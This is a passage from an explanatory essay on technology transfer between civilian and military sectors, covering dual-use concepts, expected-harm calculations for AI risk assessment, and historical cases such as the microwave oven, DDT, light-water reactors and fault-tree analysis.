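# Technology Transfer Between Civilian and Military Sectors and Its Role in AI Risk Assessment

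## What civilian-military technology transfer is

Civilian-military technology transfer is the movement, in either direction, of devices, knowledge, people, data, methods or production capacity between the military sector (the armed forces and the firms that supply them) and the civilian economy. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) risk assessment because assessors usually assume particular users and a particular setting for an AI system, and a transfer changes them.

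The microwave oven came out of military radar. During the Second World War, the American firm Raytheon made magnetrons, the vacuum tubes that generate a radar's microwaves. By his own account, retold by the Linda Hall Library, Raytheon engineer Percy Spencer was standing near a running magnetron when he noticed that the candy bar in his pocket had melted. Raytheon began selling an oven in 1947. It cost $3,000, weighed about 750 pounds and stood six feet tall, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Percy Spencer*, and used the same tubes that the company made for military radar (MIT Technology Review, 1999). A kitchen version took much longer. In *Dual-Use Technologies*, a lecture to Japanese engineers, Branscomb (1990) put the wait for a commercial profit at about 15 years. One obstacle was the tube, which cost $135 when a consumer oven needed one that cost no more than $30.

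Computers have moved the other way, from civilian to military use. William Perry, US Secretary of Defense in the mid-1990s, said that the electronics, semiconductors and software his department depended on mostly had commercial equivalents, so it did not need to maintain a separate capability in them. A Potomac Institute for Policy Studies report on dual use opens with his remark. Branscomb describes an early case from the late 1980s, when Raytheon sold the armed forces a ruggedised copy of a new commercial computer, the VAX, for about 30 percent more than the ordinary machine. A computer developed specially for the military might have cost ten times as much as its commercial equivalent. The product still did poorly because the services were slow to accept buying off the shelf.

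### Spin-off, spin-on, spillover and dual use

Spin-off is the transfer of technology from military to civilian use, and spin-on is the transfer of technology from civilian to military use. Some writers, including Sezal and Giumelli (2022) in *Technology transfer and defence sector dynamics*, say "spin-in" instead of "spin-on".

In economics, spillover is a benefit or harm from research that falls on people other than those who paid for it. Many authors use the word loosely as a synonym for spin-off. The microwave oven was a case of both, because the Japanese and Korean firms that later took market share from Raytheon gained from wartime radar work they had not paid for. But spillover can occur without a change of sector, as when one arms maker copies another's alloy, and a technology can change sector with very little spillover, as may happen when an army buys commercial computers at full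 price.

A technology can be dual-use without ever being transferred between the civilian and military sectors. Harris's doctoral thesis on the British defence industry, *Dual-use Technology Transfer Between Defence and Non-defence Markets*, takes its definition from Molas-Gallart's *Which way to go?* (1997), where a dual-use technology is one with current or potential applications in both sectors. Because potential applications count, the magnetron was already dual-use in 1944, before anyone sold a microwave oven. The transfer came later and might never have happened. Sezal and Giumelli likewise treat a technology developed for defence as dual-use as soon as it is applicable in civilian life, whether or not anyone has applied it there, while "transfer" implies an event with a before and an after.

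Much dual-use technology never moves between the civilian and military sectors. Branscomb named three conditions for a flow between them: a legal right to the information, enough experience with the technology to absorb it, and an opportunity to apply it in the other sector. He thought firms often met only two of these conditions, and that very little transfer resulted.

Philosophers dispute whether dual use is a property of the object itself. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel 2024) describes three positions. Determinists locate dual use in an object's intrinsic qualities, contextualists in its social setting, and intentionalists in what someone means to do with it. On the intentionalist view virtually any object qualifies, so the term cannot separate dual-use objects from others. Hähnel favours a contextualist account that borrows from the other two. On all of these views, dual use remains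 distinct from transfer, which requires someone to move the technology from one sector to the other.

"Dual use" has two established senses, which are easily confused. In defence economics and export control, it means civilian and military. In research ethics, especially in the life sciences, it means beneficial and harmful. For example, an experiment that makes a pathogen more transmissible in order to understand it could also help someone start an epidemic. The senses overlap, but some cases fit only one. An army hospital that adopts a civilian antibiotic is putting it to a military use that harms nobody, while a private poisoner can misuse a laboratory method with no army involved.

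Legal definitions of "dual use" include both senses. The EU's 2021 export regulation, which Hähnel quotes, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, including anything that can help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The term's origin is also a little unclear. Hähnel traces it to export control, while MIx's *Defining "Dual-Use"*, a guide for start-up founders hosted at MIT, traces it to nuclear materials after the Second World War. The two accounts may describe the same origin, since early export controls dealt largely with nuclear technology. Below, "dual use" has the civilian-military sense.

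### What moves, and by what route

Transfers of finished objects are the easiest to see but may be the least important. Branscomb used "spin-off" and "spin-on" only for objects, and distinguished them from more underlying kinds of transfer, which include the tools and processes for making things, the public stock of scientific knowledge, and the work of engineering teams that serve both markets. At Hughes, for example, the same engineers built commercial and military communications satellites. Branscomb judged the movement of finished products between the sectors to be among the weakest links in the American system, and said that technologies travel mainly through people and much less through documents.

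People who move between civilian and military work bring their methods with them. In 1988 the Japanese aircraft maker Shin Meiwa, which had made military aircraft in small runs, took its first order from Boeing and had to learn to produce in volume. It appointed a general manager for aircraft who had never worked in the industry. His background was in consumer durables, including refrigerated showcases for supermarkets, and his production system was new to the military side of the firm. *Pathways of Technological Diffusion in Japan*, an excerpt in MIT Sloan Management Review from a book by the political scientist Richard Samuels, describes the case.

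Molas-Gallart divided what is transferred between the sectors into outputs and inputs. Outputs are products, services, codified knowledge and management techniques. Inputs are the plant, research facilities and workforce skills used to produce them. Neither his scheme nor Branscomb's has a separate category for data. That was reasonable in the 1990s but is a gap now, because the images or text used to train an AI system can pass from one sector to the other without any machines or engineers moving.

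Technology transfer doesn't require physical movement. As Harris stresses, the technology has to reach a new application, and a firm can do that inside an existing plant. This is why Molas-Gallart's 1997 typology sorts transfers by how they happen. It distinguishes transfers within a single organisation from those between two or more. It also distinguishes "adaptational" transfers, which include work to adapt the technology to its new use, from "straight" transfers, which don't.

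| | Without adaptation ("straight") | With adaptation ("adaptational") |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one organisation** | A firm sells an existing product, or reuses a stored design, in the other sector | A firm reworks its own technology for a new market, as Raytheon did with the magnetron |
| **Between two or more** | Licences, technology brokers, publications, shared test facilities | Joint research programmes, partnerships, new companies set up to commercialise a technology |

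The ruggedised VAX belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, because one company designed the computer and another hardened it. (A "spin-off company", in the same cell, is a new firm that leaves its parent, and it need have nothing to do with the military.)

According to Molas-Gallart, straight mechanisms require no change in how a defence firm organises its research and production, while adaptational ones are more ambitious and riskier. Harris accepts the distinction but would prefer a scale to a dichotomy, since adaptation comes in degrees. Harris seems right. EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, contrasts nuts and bolts, which are dual-use as they stand, with vehicles and satellite navigation, which become dual-use after adaptation. The amount of work needed evidently varies a good deal within the second group.

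"Risk" in this literature means commercial risk, the chance that a firm spends money on adapting a technology and fails to sell the result. Ranking transfers by their risk to other people may give a different order. A straight transfer can be cheap and commercially safe for the seller but still reach users the product wasn't designed for.

### How opinion about the flow changed

For much of the period after 1945, many people in the United States believed that military research fed civilian industry, though others always disputed this. *Interdiffusion of Military and Civil Technologies in the United States of America* describes a debate that lasted through most of the post-war years, in which one camp credited spin-off, or "trickle-down", with founding whole industries and giving the country a substantial advantage.

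By the end of the 1980s, Japan had made it urgent to know how freely knowledge moved between the civilian and military sectors. Branscomb showed how much the answer mattered by comparing American and Japanese spending on research and development. If knowledge moved freely, all American spending counted, and it was three times Japan's. If no knowledge moved, only non-defence spending counted, and as a share of national product it was two-thirds of Japan's. He believed neither extreme was true.

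His own explanation was that the direction of transfer depends on the age of the technology. A young technology offers a new function in small volumes at high cost, which suits a military buyer. As it matures, it sells in large volumes and improves in small, steady steps, driven by the civilian market. Microelectronics had already matured. The US government had been an important early customer, but by 1990 it accounted for less than a tenth of the market, so military electronics drew mostly on civilian technology. His explanation still allows for new technologies to start on the military side.

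*Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992; usually cited under the name of co-author John Alic) went further. According to a summary by the bookseller Menrva Books, it argued that spin-off had never been an effective way to enrich commercial technology, and was at best a weak and expensive substitute for supporting that technology directly. People often remember the book as saying that spin-off had declined, but the claim that it was never effective is different and harder to establish, because it requires explaining away the successes. The claim is also about spin-off as a policy, so it is compatible with many individual spin-offs.

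Samuels (1994) presents Japan as a contrasting case in *Rich Nation, Strong Army*. From 1868 to 1945, Japan developed technology to build military strength. Its post-war planners put commercial technology first, and Japan became a leader in dual-use technologies while spending little on defence. In the United States, nearly one in three scientists and engineers was working on defence-related research at the end of the Cold War. The comparison shows that a country can develop advanced dual-use technology by putting civilian technology first. It is weaker evidence that defence research held American industry back, because the two economies differed in many other ways.

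The Office of Technology Assessment's *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994), a report to the US Congress, gave another reason why the flow of technology between the sectors might have declined. The American defence industry had become largely isolated from the commercial one over four decades of Cold War. The Soviet defence industry was even more isolated, and Harris observes that massive investment in defence there produced little visible benefit for the civilian economy.

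More recent interviews support this. Sezal and Giumelli interviewed 21 representatives of Dutch defence companies in 2020 and concluded that knowledge moves in both directions, but in most cases from the civilian sector to defence. The result may not apply to the United States, because the Netherlands has many small firms and no giant military research agency. People inside defence companies can also more easily see what comes in than what leaves, and interviews cannot measure the size of spin-off, which requires patent or spending data.

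None of these sources claims that spin-off has stopped. The safest reading is that spin-on became more common than spin-off in electronics and computing, while spin-off continued at a disputed rate.

### Risk assessment and scope

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Assessors often multiply the likelihood by the harm. The scope of an assessment is the uses, users and consequences it covers, though some assessors leave the reader to infer it.

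Suppose an engineer in 1944 had assessed the magnetron as a part of naval radar. The users would have been trained crews, the number of sets limited, and the main hazard perhaps burns to technicians working on live equipment. Magnetrons are now also used in microwave ovens. There are millions of these ovens, their users are untrained and include children, and safety depends on a door that cuts the power when it opens. Even if the 1944 assessment had been entirely correct, an oven manufacturer who relied on it would have had no reason to think about the door.

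A narrow scope is therefore not a fault in itself. An assessor has to stop somewhere, and the engineer of 1944 could hardly have foreseen the oven. It becomes a problem when a reader treats a finding about one use as a judgment of the whole technology, or when the assessor leaves out a transfer they could have foreseen.

Hähnel proposes that an assessment of dual-use risk should identify the type of risk, who would misuse the technology and who would be harmed. Moving a technology between sectors can change each of these. The list fits deliberate misuse better than accidents, because accidents involve no malicious actor, and much of the harm that follows a transfer may well be accidental. In his own AI example, a pattern-recognition algorithm that selects military targets could be adapted to identify cancer cells. Accidental errors could kill a bystander in the military use or leave a tumour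 untreated in the medical one, and the error rate on one kind of image can't be used to predict the error rate on the other.

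## How a transfer changes a risk estimate

In a risk estimate, the target-selecting algorithm and its tumour-finding copy need separate entries. An assessor can work out the expected harm in each setting and then add up the results:

> Expected harm = the sum, over all settings, of (number of uses × probability of serious failure or misuse per use × harm per event)

A setting is a group of uses similar enough to share one failure rate. The harm per event is an average, in whatever unit the assessor chooses, such as deaths or dollars. The probability of misuse is usually the least certain number in the formula, because it depends on what other people decide.

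Expected harm is also an average, so it doesn't show how widely the outcomes could vary. Suppose two million devices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures is 200, and the actual number will usually fall between about 170 and 230. If they all run the same software, and the 1 in 10,000 is the chance of a flaw that disables every device, the expected number is still 200, but most likely none will fail, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all two million will. Copies of an AI model share the model's flaws, so an assessor concerned about catastrophes needs to consider the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

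### What a transfer alters

A transfer most obviously changes scale. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, distinguishes the range of a technology's uses from their variety. Screws have a wide range of uses, since nearly every industry fastens things with them, but little variety, while computers have both. In the formula, a wider range mostly raises the number of uses, while greater variety adds settings. New settings are harder for assessors to handle, because they can scale up an existing entry but may not notice that one is missing.

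A transfer also changes who uses a technology, as when magnetrons went from trained radar crews to home cooks with microwave ovens. A larger group of users will probably include more people who intend harm.

Operating conditions often get worse when a civilian technology enters military use, because an enemy is trying to make it fail. Radio is an early example. According to Ding and Dafoe, navies first saw electronic warfare in the Russo-Japanese conflict of 1904, and in the First World War the French and British jammed and spoofed the signals of German bombers. A failure rate from peacetime commercial radio would have been a poor predictor of how often radio failed in either war.

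Some safeguards are built into a product, like a microwave oven's door switch, but others depend on the organisation around it and are lost in a transfer unless somebody carries them over. Foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, depend heavily on these organisational safeguards. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on telling civilian from military uses of these models, points to the platform policies that determine who can use a model and how the company detects violations. Those policies may no longer apply when an armed force runs a copy on its own network. A transfer can also change liability. A consumer injured by a faulty product can often sue the maker, which gives the maker a reason to reduce failures, but a soldier often has less recourse.

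A transfer can also speed up development. Civilian buyers may pay for many more versions of a technology than an army would, and each new version makes earlier assessments less reliable. Manufacturers also find and fix faults sooner, so faster development could increase or reduce harm overall.

Some transfers lower risk directly because they spread a safety method. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault-tree analysis for the Minuteman missile. The method calculates a system's chance of failure from those of its parts, and civil aviation and the nuclear industry later adopted it. A transferred product can also reduce harm by replacing something more dangerous. The formula includes this reduction only if the assessor subtracts the harm the older product would have done.

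### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An army buys 2,000 obstacle-avoidance systems for its trucks, and a manufacturer may later sell the technology in garden mowers. Each system counts as one use over its working life.

| | Systems | Chance of serious failure or misuse | Harm per event | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army trucks | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 5 units | 100 units |
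| Garden mowers, if the transfer happens | 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 unit | 200 units |

Each system in a mower does 1/500 as much harm as one in a truck, but there are 1,000 times as many mowers, so they do twice as much harm in total.

An assessor who considers only the army gets an expected harm of 100. If the transfer has a 50 percent chance of happening, the spin-off adds 0.5 × 200 = 100, for a total of 200.

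But mower makers might have obtained the technology without the army, perhaps from a university or a toy company. If they had a 40 percent chance of doing so, the military programme raised the chance only from 40 to 50 percent. Then (0.5 − 0.4) × 200 = 20 units of civilian harm are due to the programme, and its total harm is 120 units.

Each of the three totals correctly answers a different question. The army's safety officer needs the 100 from trucks. The 200 is the harm to expect from the technology in both sectors, and half of it concerns whoever regulates mowers, wherever the technology came from. A government deciding whether to fund the programme needs the 120.

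Using the wrong total can reverse a decision. Suppose the programme's benefits are worth 110 units. A government that leaves out the spin-off will put the cost at 100 and wrongly approve the programme. If the benefits are worth 150, a government that includes the spin-off but ignores what would have happened anyway will put the cost at 200 and wrongly reject it.

People who include spin-offs therefore need to state two probabilities, one with the military programme and one without it. They also need to avoid double counting, since a civilian regulator may already have included the same mowers in its own estimate. People who exclude spin-offs can present the 100 units as the risk of army use, but not as the total harm from the programme. Here the error would be only 20 units, which is small next to the uncertainty in the other inputs. If mower makers had no other route to the technology, the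 programme would add 100 units of civilian harm, and leaving that out would halve the estimate.

Excluding spin-offs can even overstate the harm. Suppose mower makers develop a test, once mowers are on sale, that prevents half of all truck failures, and the army adopts it. Military harm falls from 100 to 50 if the transfer happens, so with a 50% chance of transfer, the expected military harm is 75. Adding the 20 units of extra civilian harm gives 95, less than the 100 an assessor would get by ignoring the mowers.

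### The counterfactual problem

The 40 percent is the hardest number in the example to defend, because it describes what would have happened without the military programme, which nobody can observe. The answer depends heavily on it. At 10 percent the programme adds 80 units of civilian harm, and at 50 percent it adds none. The added harm could be negative if the army hired the engineers who would otherwise have built the civilian version, or classified their work.

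History gives no default probability that civilians would have developed a technology without the military. Ding and Dafoe note that military investment played a crucial role in incubating some widely used technologies, such as the transistor, which the US Army Signal Corps helped develop. They also point out that commercial developers started steam engines and electricity, so military investment isn't always necessary. Assuming that civilians would never have got a technology is as strong a claim as assuming that they certainly would have.

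The subtraction is also correct only if the civilian product would have been the same with or without the army. A system designed for gardens from the start might fail half as often as one adapted from a truck. The expected civilian harm without the army would then be 0.4 × 100 = 40, and the programme would add 60 units instead of 20. If the programme only brings a product forward by five years, it adds the harm of those five years and little after that.

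### Theories of when transfer is likely

The 50 percent chance of transfer is also an invented figure. Several theories help an assessor judge whether such a figure should be high or low, but none produces a probability.

#### The age of the technology

Cowan and Foray (1995), in *Quandaries in the economics of dual technologies*, tied spillovers from military to civilian research to the stage of a technology's life. A new technology is typically not well understood and takes considerable learning to develop (Cowan and Foray, *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning*). What military engineers discover at that stage, such as which designs don't work, is useful to almost anyone. Later work refines particular products, and the two sectors want different refinements. Branscomb also considered a technology's age, but used it to explain which way technology flows rather than how much the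 sectors have to share.

If this is right, transfer is most likely when assessors know least about failure rates. An early risk estimate would therefore have to combine a high chance of transfer with an uncertain probability of harm.

The main objection to the theory is that people can reliably identify a technology's stage only in retrospect, and a technology can return to an early stage. Neural networks were decades old when deep learning made them practically a new technology in the early 2010s. Applying the theory to a specific technique instead of a whole field reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it.

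Even when one sector has technology to share, organisations can also prevent the transfer. The US Technology Reinvestment Project of the 1990s was meant to serve both sectors. But the government put the Pentagon's research agency in charge, so managers had to justify projects mainly by their value to defence, as *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts.

Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, used patents belonging to organisations serving defence and found no difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies diffuse. This counts against lowering every estimate for military technology on the assumption that secrecy slows its spread. However, patents are public, so the result may not hold for the most secret work.

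#### Strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask which technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of a state. They propose another product of three factors:

> Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect that the firm or military service making a decision doesn't fully consider, and "nationalization" is the degree to which that effect favours one country over its rivals (not state ownership). Because the factors multiply, a technology that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it fails the externality test.

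Only the externality factor is relevant to transfer. Many dual-use technologies, including computers, improve many other activities. Ding and Dafoe argue that people trying to maximise benefits in one sector don't count the effects in the other. Most economists aren't trained in security effects, and military strategists don't focus on economic ones. The paper discusses benefits and supply risks far more than accidents, but the same incentives would lead an army to overlook harm to mower owners.

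One objection is that a high score doesn't mean a technology will transfer, as Ding and Dafoe's own account of American military software shows. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon's weapons systems used 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon responded by promoting a new standard language, Ada, which kept military software apart from a commercial sector that was advancing much faster. Ding and Dafoe quote a 1989 Office of Technology Assessment report that found separate defence and commercial businesses that often did not share technology. They treat this as a failure to recognise a strategic asset, but it also matters for estimating the chance of transfer, because it shows that software can be valuable to both sectors and still move slowly between them.

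Their causal claim is that states better at identifying strategic assets will tend to gain more wealth and power. They also concede that nobody can fully test this, because too many other things affect wealth and power. They reply that the theory, like deterrence theory, is meant for diagnosis. This is a fair defence of a tool for policymakers, but it doesn't give a risk assessor a forecast.

#### Electricity as a model

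*Engines of Power* makes more specific predictions, about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which are used across most of an economy and keep improving. Ding and Dafoe argue that such a technology changes armed forces through many applications at once, and indirectly by making the industries that supply them more productive. They call the result a general-purpose military transformation. It is slow because it needs new skills, organisations and other inventions. For example, the British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central director.

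A general-purpose technology has more civilian than military uses, so most of its development happens in civilian industry. Armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry should therefore gain the most from it. Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Britain with Russia, whose electrical industry was weak. One of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. To check whether Russia was behind in everything, they also looked at submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology. The gap in submarines was much smaller, and Russia's best classes matched their foreign counterparts.

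The theory implies that an assessor should expect spin-on for any general-purpose technology but shouldn't trust early estimates of its scale. In the late 1940s, a US Department of Commerce survey estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the country's needs. An assessor who used that figure as the number of uses in the formula would have been wrong by several orders of magnitude.

The political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz offer a rival view that commercially driven technologies spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces, though for Horowitz this is only one possible scenario. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a single dynamo is not the same as electrifying an army. Their reply works for military effectiveness, which depends on broad adoption, but less well for risk, because some kinds of misuse require only one copy. A technology could transform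 armed forces slowly and still reach dangerous users quickly.

Electricity is also a single case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and their timing for AI looks doubtful. They estimated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. By 2024, according to Hickey, states were already experimenting with foundation models for target recognition, cyber operations and command-and-control support. These experiments don't refute the theory, because it concerns when adoption becomes widespread, and electricity had early experiments too. But Ding and Dafoe also mention evidence that new general-purpose technologies have been bringing productivity gains sooner. The 2050s estimate is therefore a poor reason to leave military use out of an assessment now.

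#### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. They rate technologies on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity, and it depends partly on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely and deeply each sector uses the technology.

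Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 weapons technologies. Military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about the rest of a country's forces. Cyber weapons and drones are also hard to distinguish from civilian technology, but they are used everywhere. Verifying a limit on them would take inspections intrusive enough to expose too many other secrets, and agreements have mostly failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this group.

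Both properties come from work on arms control, but they are also useful in a risk estimate. Quick conversion makes transfer easier and therefore more likely. When outsiders can't tell military uses from civilian ones, they can't count them, so the number of military uses stays uncertain even after the transfer. High integration means the estimate must cover many settings.

Politics is the obvious rival explanation for failed agreements. According to an article in War on the Rocks, negotiations to verify the Biological Weapons Convention also broke down over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The article still credits Vaynman and Volpe with explaining why the technology made those politics harder, which is close to their own position. They claim only that technology has an effect when other things are equal, not that it decides the outcome.

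Their choice of cases is a more serious problem for the AI forecast. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons or serve as components, such as electricity and microprocessors. Much military AI is of this kind, so the forecast extends their theory beyond the cases they tested. They say including such technologies would have made their results look stronger, because no agreements limit these technologies. But they accept that states have had little reason to want such agreements, so the absence of agreements would have proved little.

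A single rating can also go out of date. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space flights, and American analysts struggled to tell the two uses apart. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the difference was plain.

For foundation models, Hickey finds that the rating varies within the development of a single system. Data and algorithms reveal very little about their eventual use, while computing power is somewhat easier to monitor. A model trained for medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage, but the developer would still have to pay for military research, new hardware, testing and a connection to existing defence systems. An assessor can estimate these conversion costs before a transfer happens, and outsiders may notice the transfer while the work is under way.

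## Historical cases of military technology entering civilian use

DDT, the light-water reactor, the Global Positioning System (GPS) and a stolen hacking tool called EternalBlue all passed from military or intelligence use into civilian life. Each had been assessed for the risks of its earlier use and needed a new assessment after the move. The new assessments came seven months to 27 years later, though these figures depend on which documents one counts.

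### DDT

DDT is an insecticide that keeps killing insects long after spraying. A chemist first made the compound in 1874, but nobody discovered its effect on insects until 1939, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's survey *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). The discoverer, Paul Müller, worked for the Swiss firm Geigy and was looking for a product to sell to farmers. DDT was therefore a civilian invention that armed forces adopted before it returned to civilian use. The war led to mass production in the United States and brought DDT much good publicity.

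The armed forces wanted DDT mainly to kill the lice that spread typhus and the mosquitoes that spread malaria. During a typhus epidemic in Naples in the winter of 1943–44, Allied health teams blew the powder into the clothes of more than a million people. The risk was easy to defend because typhus often kills, each person got only a few puffs of powder, and dry DDT hardly passes through skin. Edmund Russell's *War and Nature* (2001) places the episode in a longer exchange in which soldiers and entomologists had borrowed chemicals, organisations and slogans from each other since the First World War.

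After 1945 DDT itself was the same, but almost everything else behind that judgement changed. Americans used about 1.35 billion pounds of it in the United States over the next three decades. They sprayed it on crops and forests year after year, so it reached fish and birds that a louse powder would never have touched, and it built up along food chains. Its persistence, which had been a selling point, became the main complaint. Army medical officers no longer decided where it was used. The federal pesticide law of 1947 mostly governed labels, and until 1964 a manufacturer could keep selling a product that the Department of Agriculture had declined to register.

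Scientists warned of DDT's hazards as early as the mid-1940s, but the public took little notice until the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962. Between 1963 and 1969, four government committees recommended phasing DDT out. On 14 June 1972, after a seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript, William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, cancelled the remaining crop uses from the end of that year. He cited DDT's persistence, its spread through the environment, its build-up in food chains and its toxic effects, and he found that farmers had less harmful substitutes. The first committee report came 18 years after civilian sales began, and the cancellation order came after 27 years.

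Opinion on DDT had changed before the EPA banned it in 1972. Americans used nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 and about 13 million in 1971, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). By then, insects had grown resistant, manufacturers had brought out better pesticides, and government departments had restricted many uses.

Ruckelshaus left public health uses and exports of DDT alone, which kept the wartime judgement intact. The EPA still advises other countries on using DDT against disease-carrying insects while keeping it out of farming. Approving DDT for killing lice in 1944 was right, and still is more or less right, but it was a mistake to treat that approval as if it also covered spraying cotton fields.

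The ban also had a drawback, because some of the main substitutes for DDT, the organophosphates, were highly toxic. The EPA and the Department of Agriculture set up a programme to teach people how to handle them. Defenders of DDT had argued all along that the alternatives were more dangerous to the user.

It is unclear how much of the civilian harm from DDT to attribute to the military. Geigy was already selling DDT to Swiss farmers during the war, so American farmers would probably have got it even without the military, though perhaps a few years later, and they might have adopted it less eagerly.

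### Light-water reactors

The US Navy developed light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool their fuel, to power submarines. The same programme produced the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The design moved into civilian use along with the engineers and suppliers who knew how to build it.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) argues that the Navy's early work decided which reactor the world would use, through technological lock-in. Firms learn from each reactor they build how to build the next one better, so a design with an early lead can take over the market even if a rival would have been better in the long run. By his account, light water reactors dominate even though experts consider them inferior to other reactor technologies. If he is right, the counterfactual for this transfer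 is a world with different reactors, and an assessor would need to know how safe those would have been, which nobody knows.

Experts were confident that if the fuel in an early civilian nuclear plant melted, the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would still hold the radioactivity in. This confidence was based on small reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that in the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run one much above 200. Engineers called this practice "design by extrapolation", and it had seemed to work for coal plants. Between 1963 and 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued 38 construction permits for reactors larger than any it had licensed before the boom, and its caseload grew about twelve times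 as fast as its staff.

An older rule gives a feeling for what size does. Around 1950 the AEC's safety advisers, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed keeping people away from a reactor by a distance that depended on its power:

> Exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Under an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) safety rule, a 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site needed to be five miles from the public. A power station that delivers 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so the same rule would require about 17 miles. By the late 1960s, the AEC had long since dropped this very cautious rule and was allowing large plants fairly close to suburbs, relying on safety equipment to make up for the shorter distance.

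Larger cores made meltdowns harder to contain, a danger that building reactors far from people had partly reduced. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and a bigger core produces more of it. If a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling also fails, the fuel melts. A small plant's containment would probably survive this, but in a large plant the molten fuel might go through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, or set off an explosion that broke the building open. The manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion to their reactors.

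In October 1967, ten years after the Shippingport reactor started up, an AEC task force under William Ergen accepted that a meltdown could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. The earlier judgement that containment would hold was overturned because the civilian industry had built larger reactors some time after the design left the Navy. An assessor who checked the technology only at the time of transfer would have missed this change.

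Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. In small-scale experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model reactor. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real plant, so the experiments revealed little about real plants, and nobody knew whether emergency cooling would work in one.

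Until then, the physicist Alvin Weinberg recalled, people in the industry could say that even the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant. Afterwards they had to say that a disaster was possible but very unlikely, which required an estimate of its probability. WASH-740, a 1957 AEC study of a severe accident, estimated up to 3,400 deaths but gave only a rough expert guess at the likelihood. A 1965 update estimated worse consequences because reactors had grown larger. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes attempts to offset these results with probability estimates. By one estimate there would be no more than one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, and by another the chance was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. The AEC kept the update unpublished until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened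 to sue for it.

### Fault trees, from missiles to reactors

Fault-tree analysis, a military spin-off that Bell Laboratories devised for missiles in 1962, finally produced a usable number. A year later, Bell illustrated it with a household water heater, which is still a good example. The figures below are invented.

1. The analyst picks the failure to explain, called the top event. Here it is a burst tank.
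2. They ask what would directly cause it. The tank bursts if the water overheats and the safety valve also stays shut. Both must happen, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate.
3. They ask the same question about each cause. The water overheats if the thermostat sticks or if the wiring fails. Either is enough, so these meet at an OR gate.
4. They stop at parts whose failure rates somebody has measured, enter the rates, and work back up the tree, multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates. (Adding is slightly wrong, but close enough when the probabilities are small.)

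Suppose the thermostat sticks in 1 year out of 100, the wiring fails in 1 out of 1,000, and the valve jams in 1 out of 1,000. The chance of overheating is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 a year. The chance of a burst tank is 0.011 × 0.001 = 0.000011, or about 1 in 91,000.

The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that limescale jams the thermostat and the valve together. The total rises to about 1 in 9,000, ten times higher, and nearly all of it comes from a cause that wasn't on the original tree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Such failures were one reason the earlier reactor estimates were unreliable. When General Electric put the odds of one kind of shutdown failure at less than 1 in 400 trillion, the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer called the figures "fake probabilities". Other experts' estimates ran from 1 in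 100 to 1 in 10,000.

Fault trees came to the nuclear industry from aerospace. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for its designers, names the Minuteman missile as the method's first successful use and applies it to military and commercial aircraft. Engineers also tried the method on satellite reactors and the Hanford plants, and John Garrick developed a fairly sophisticated fault tree for a power reactor in his 1968 doctoral thesis. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had tools by 1971 that could handle a reactor's long chains of failures.

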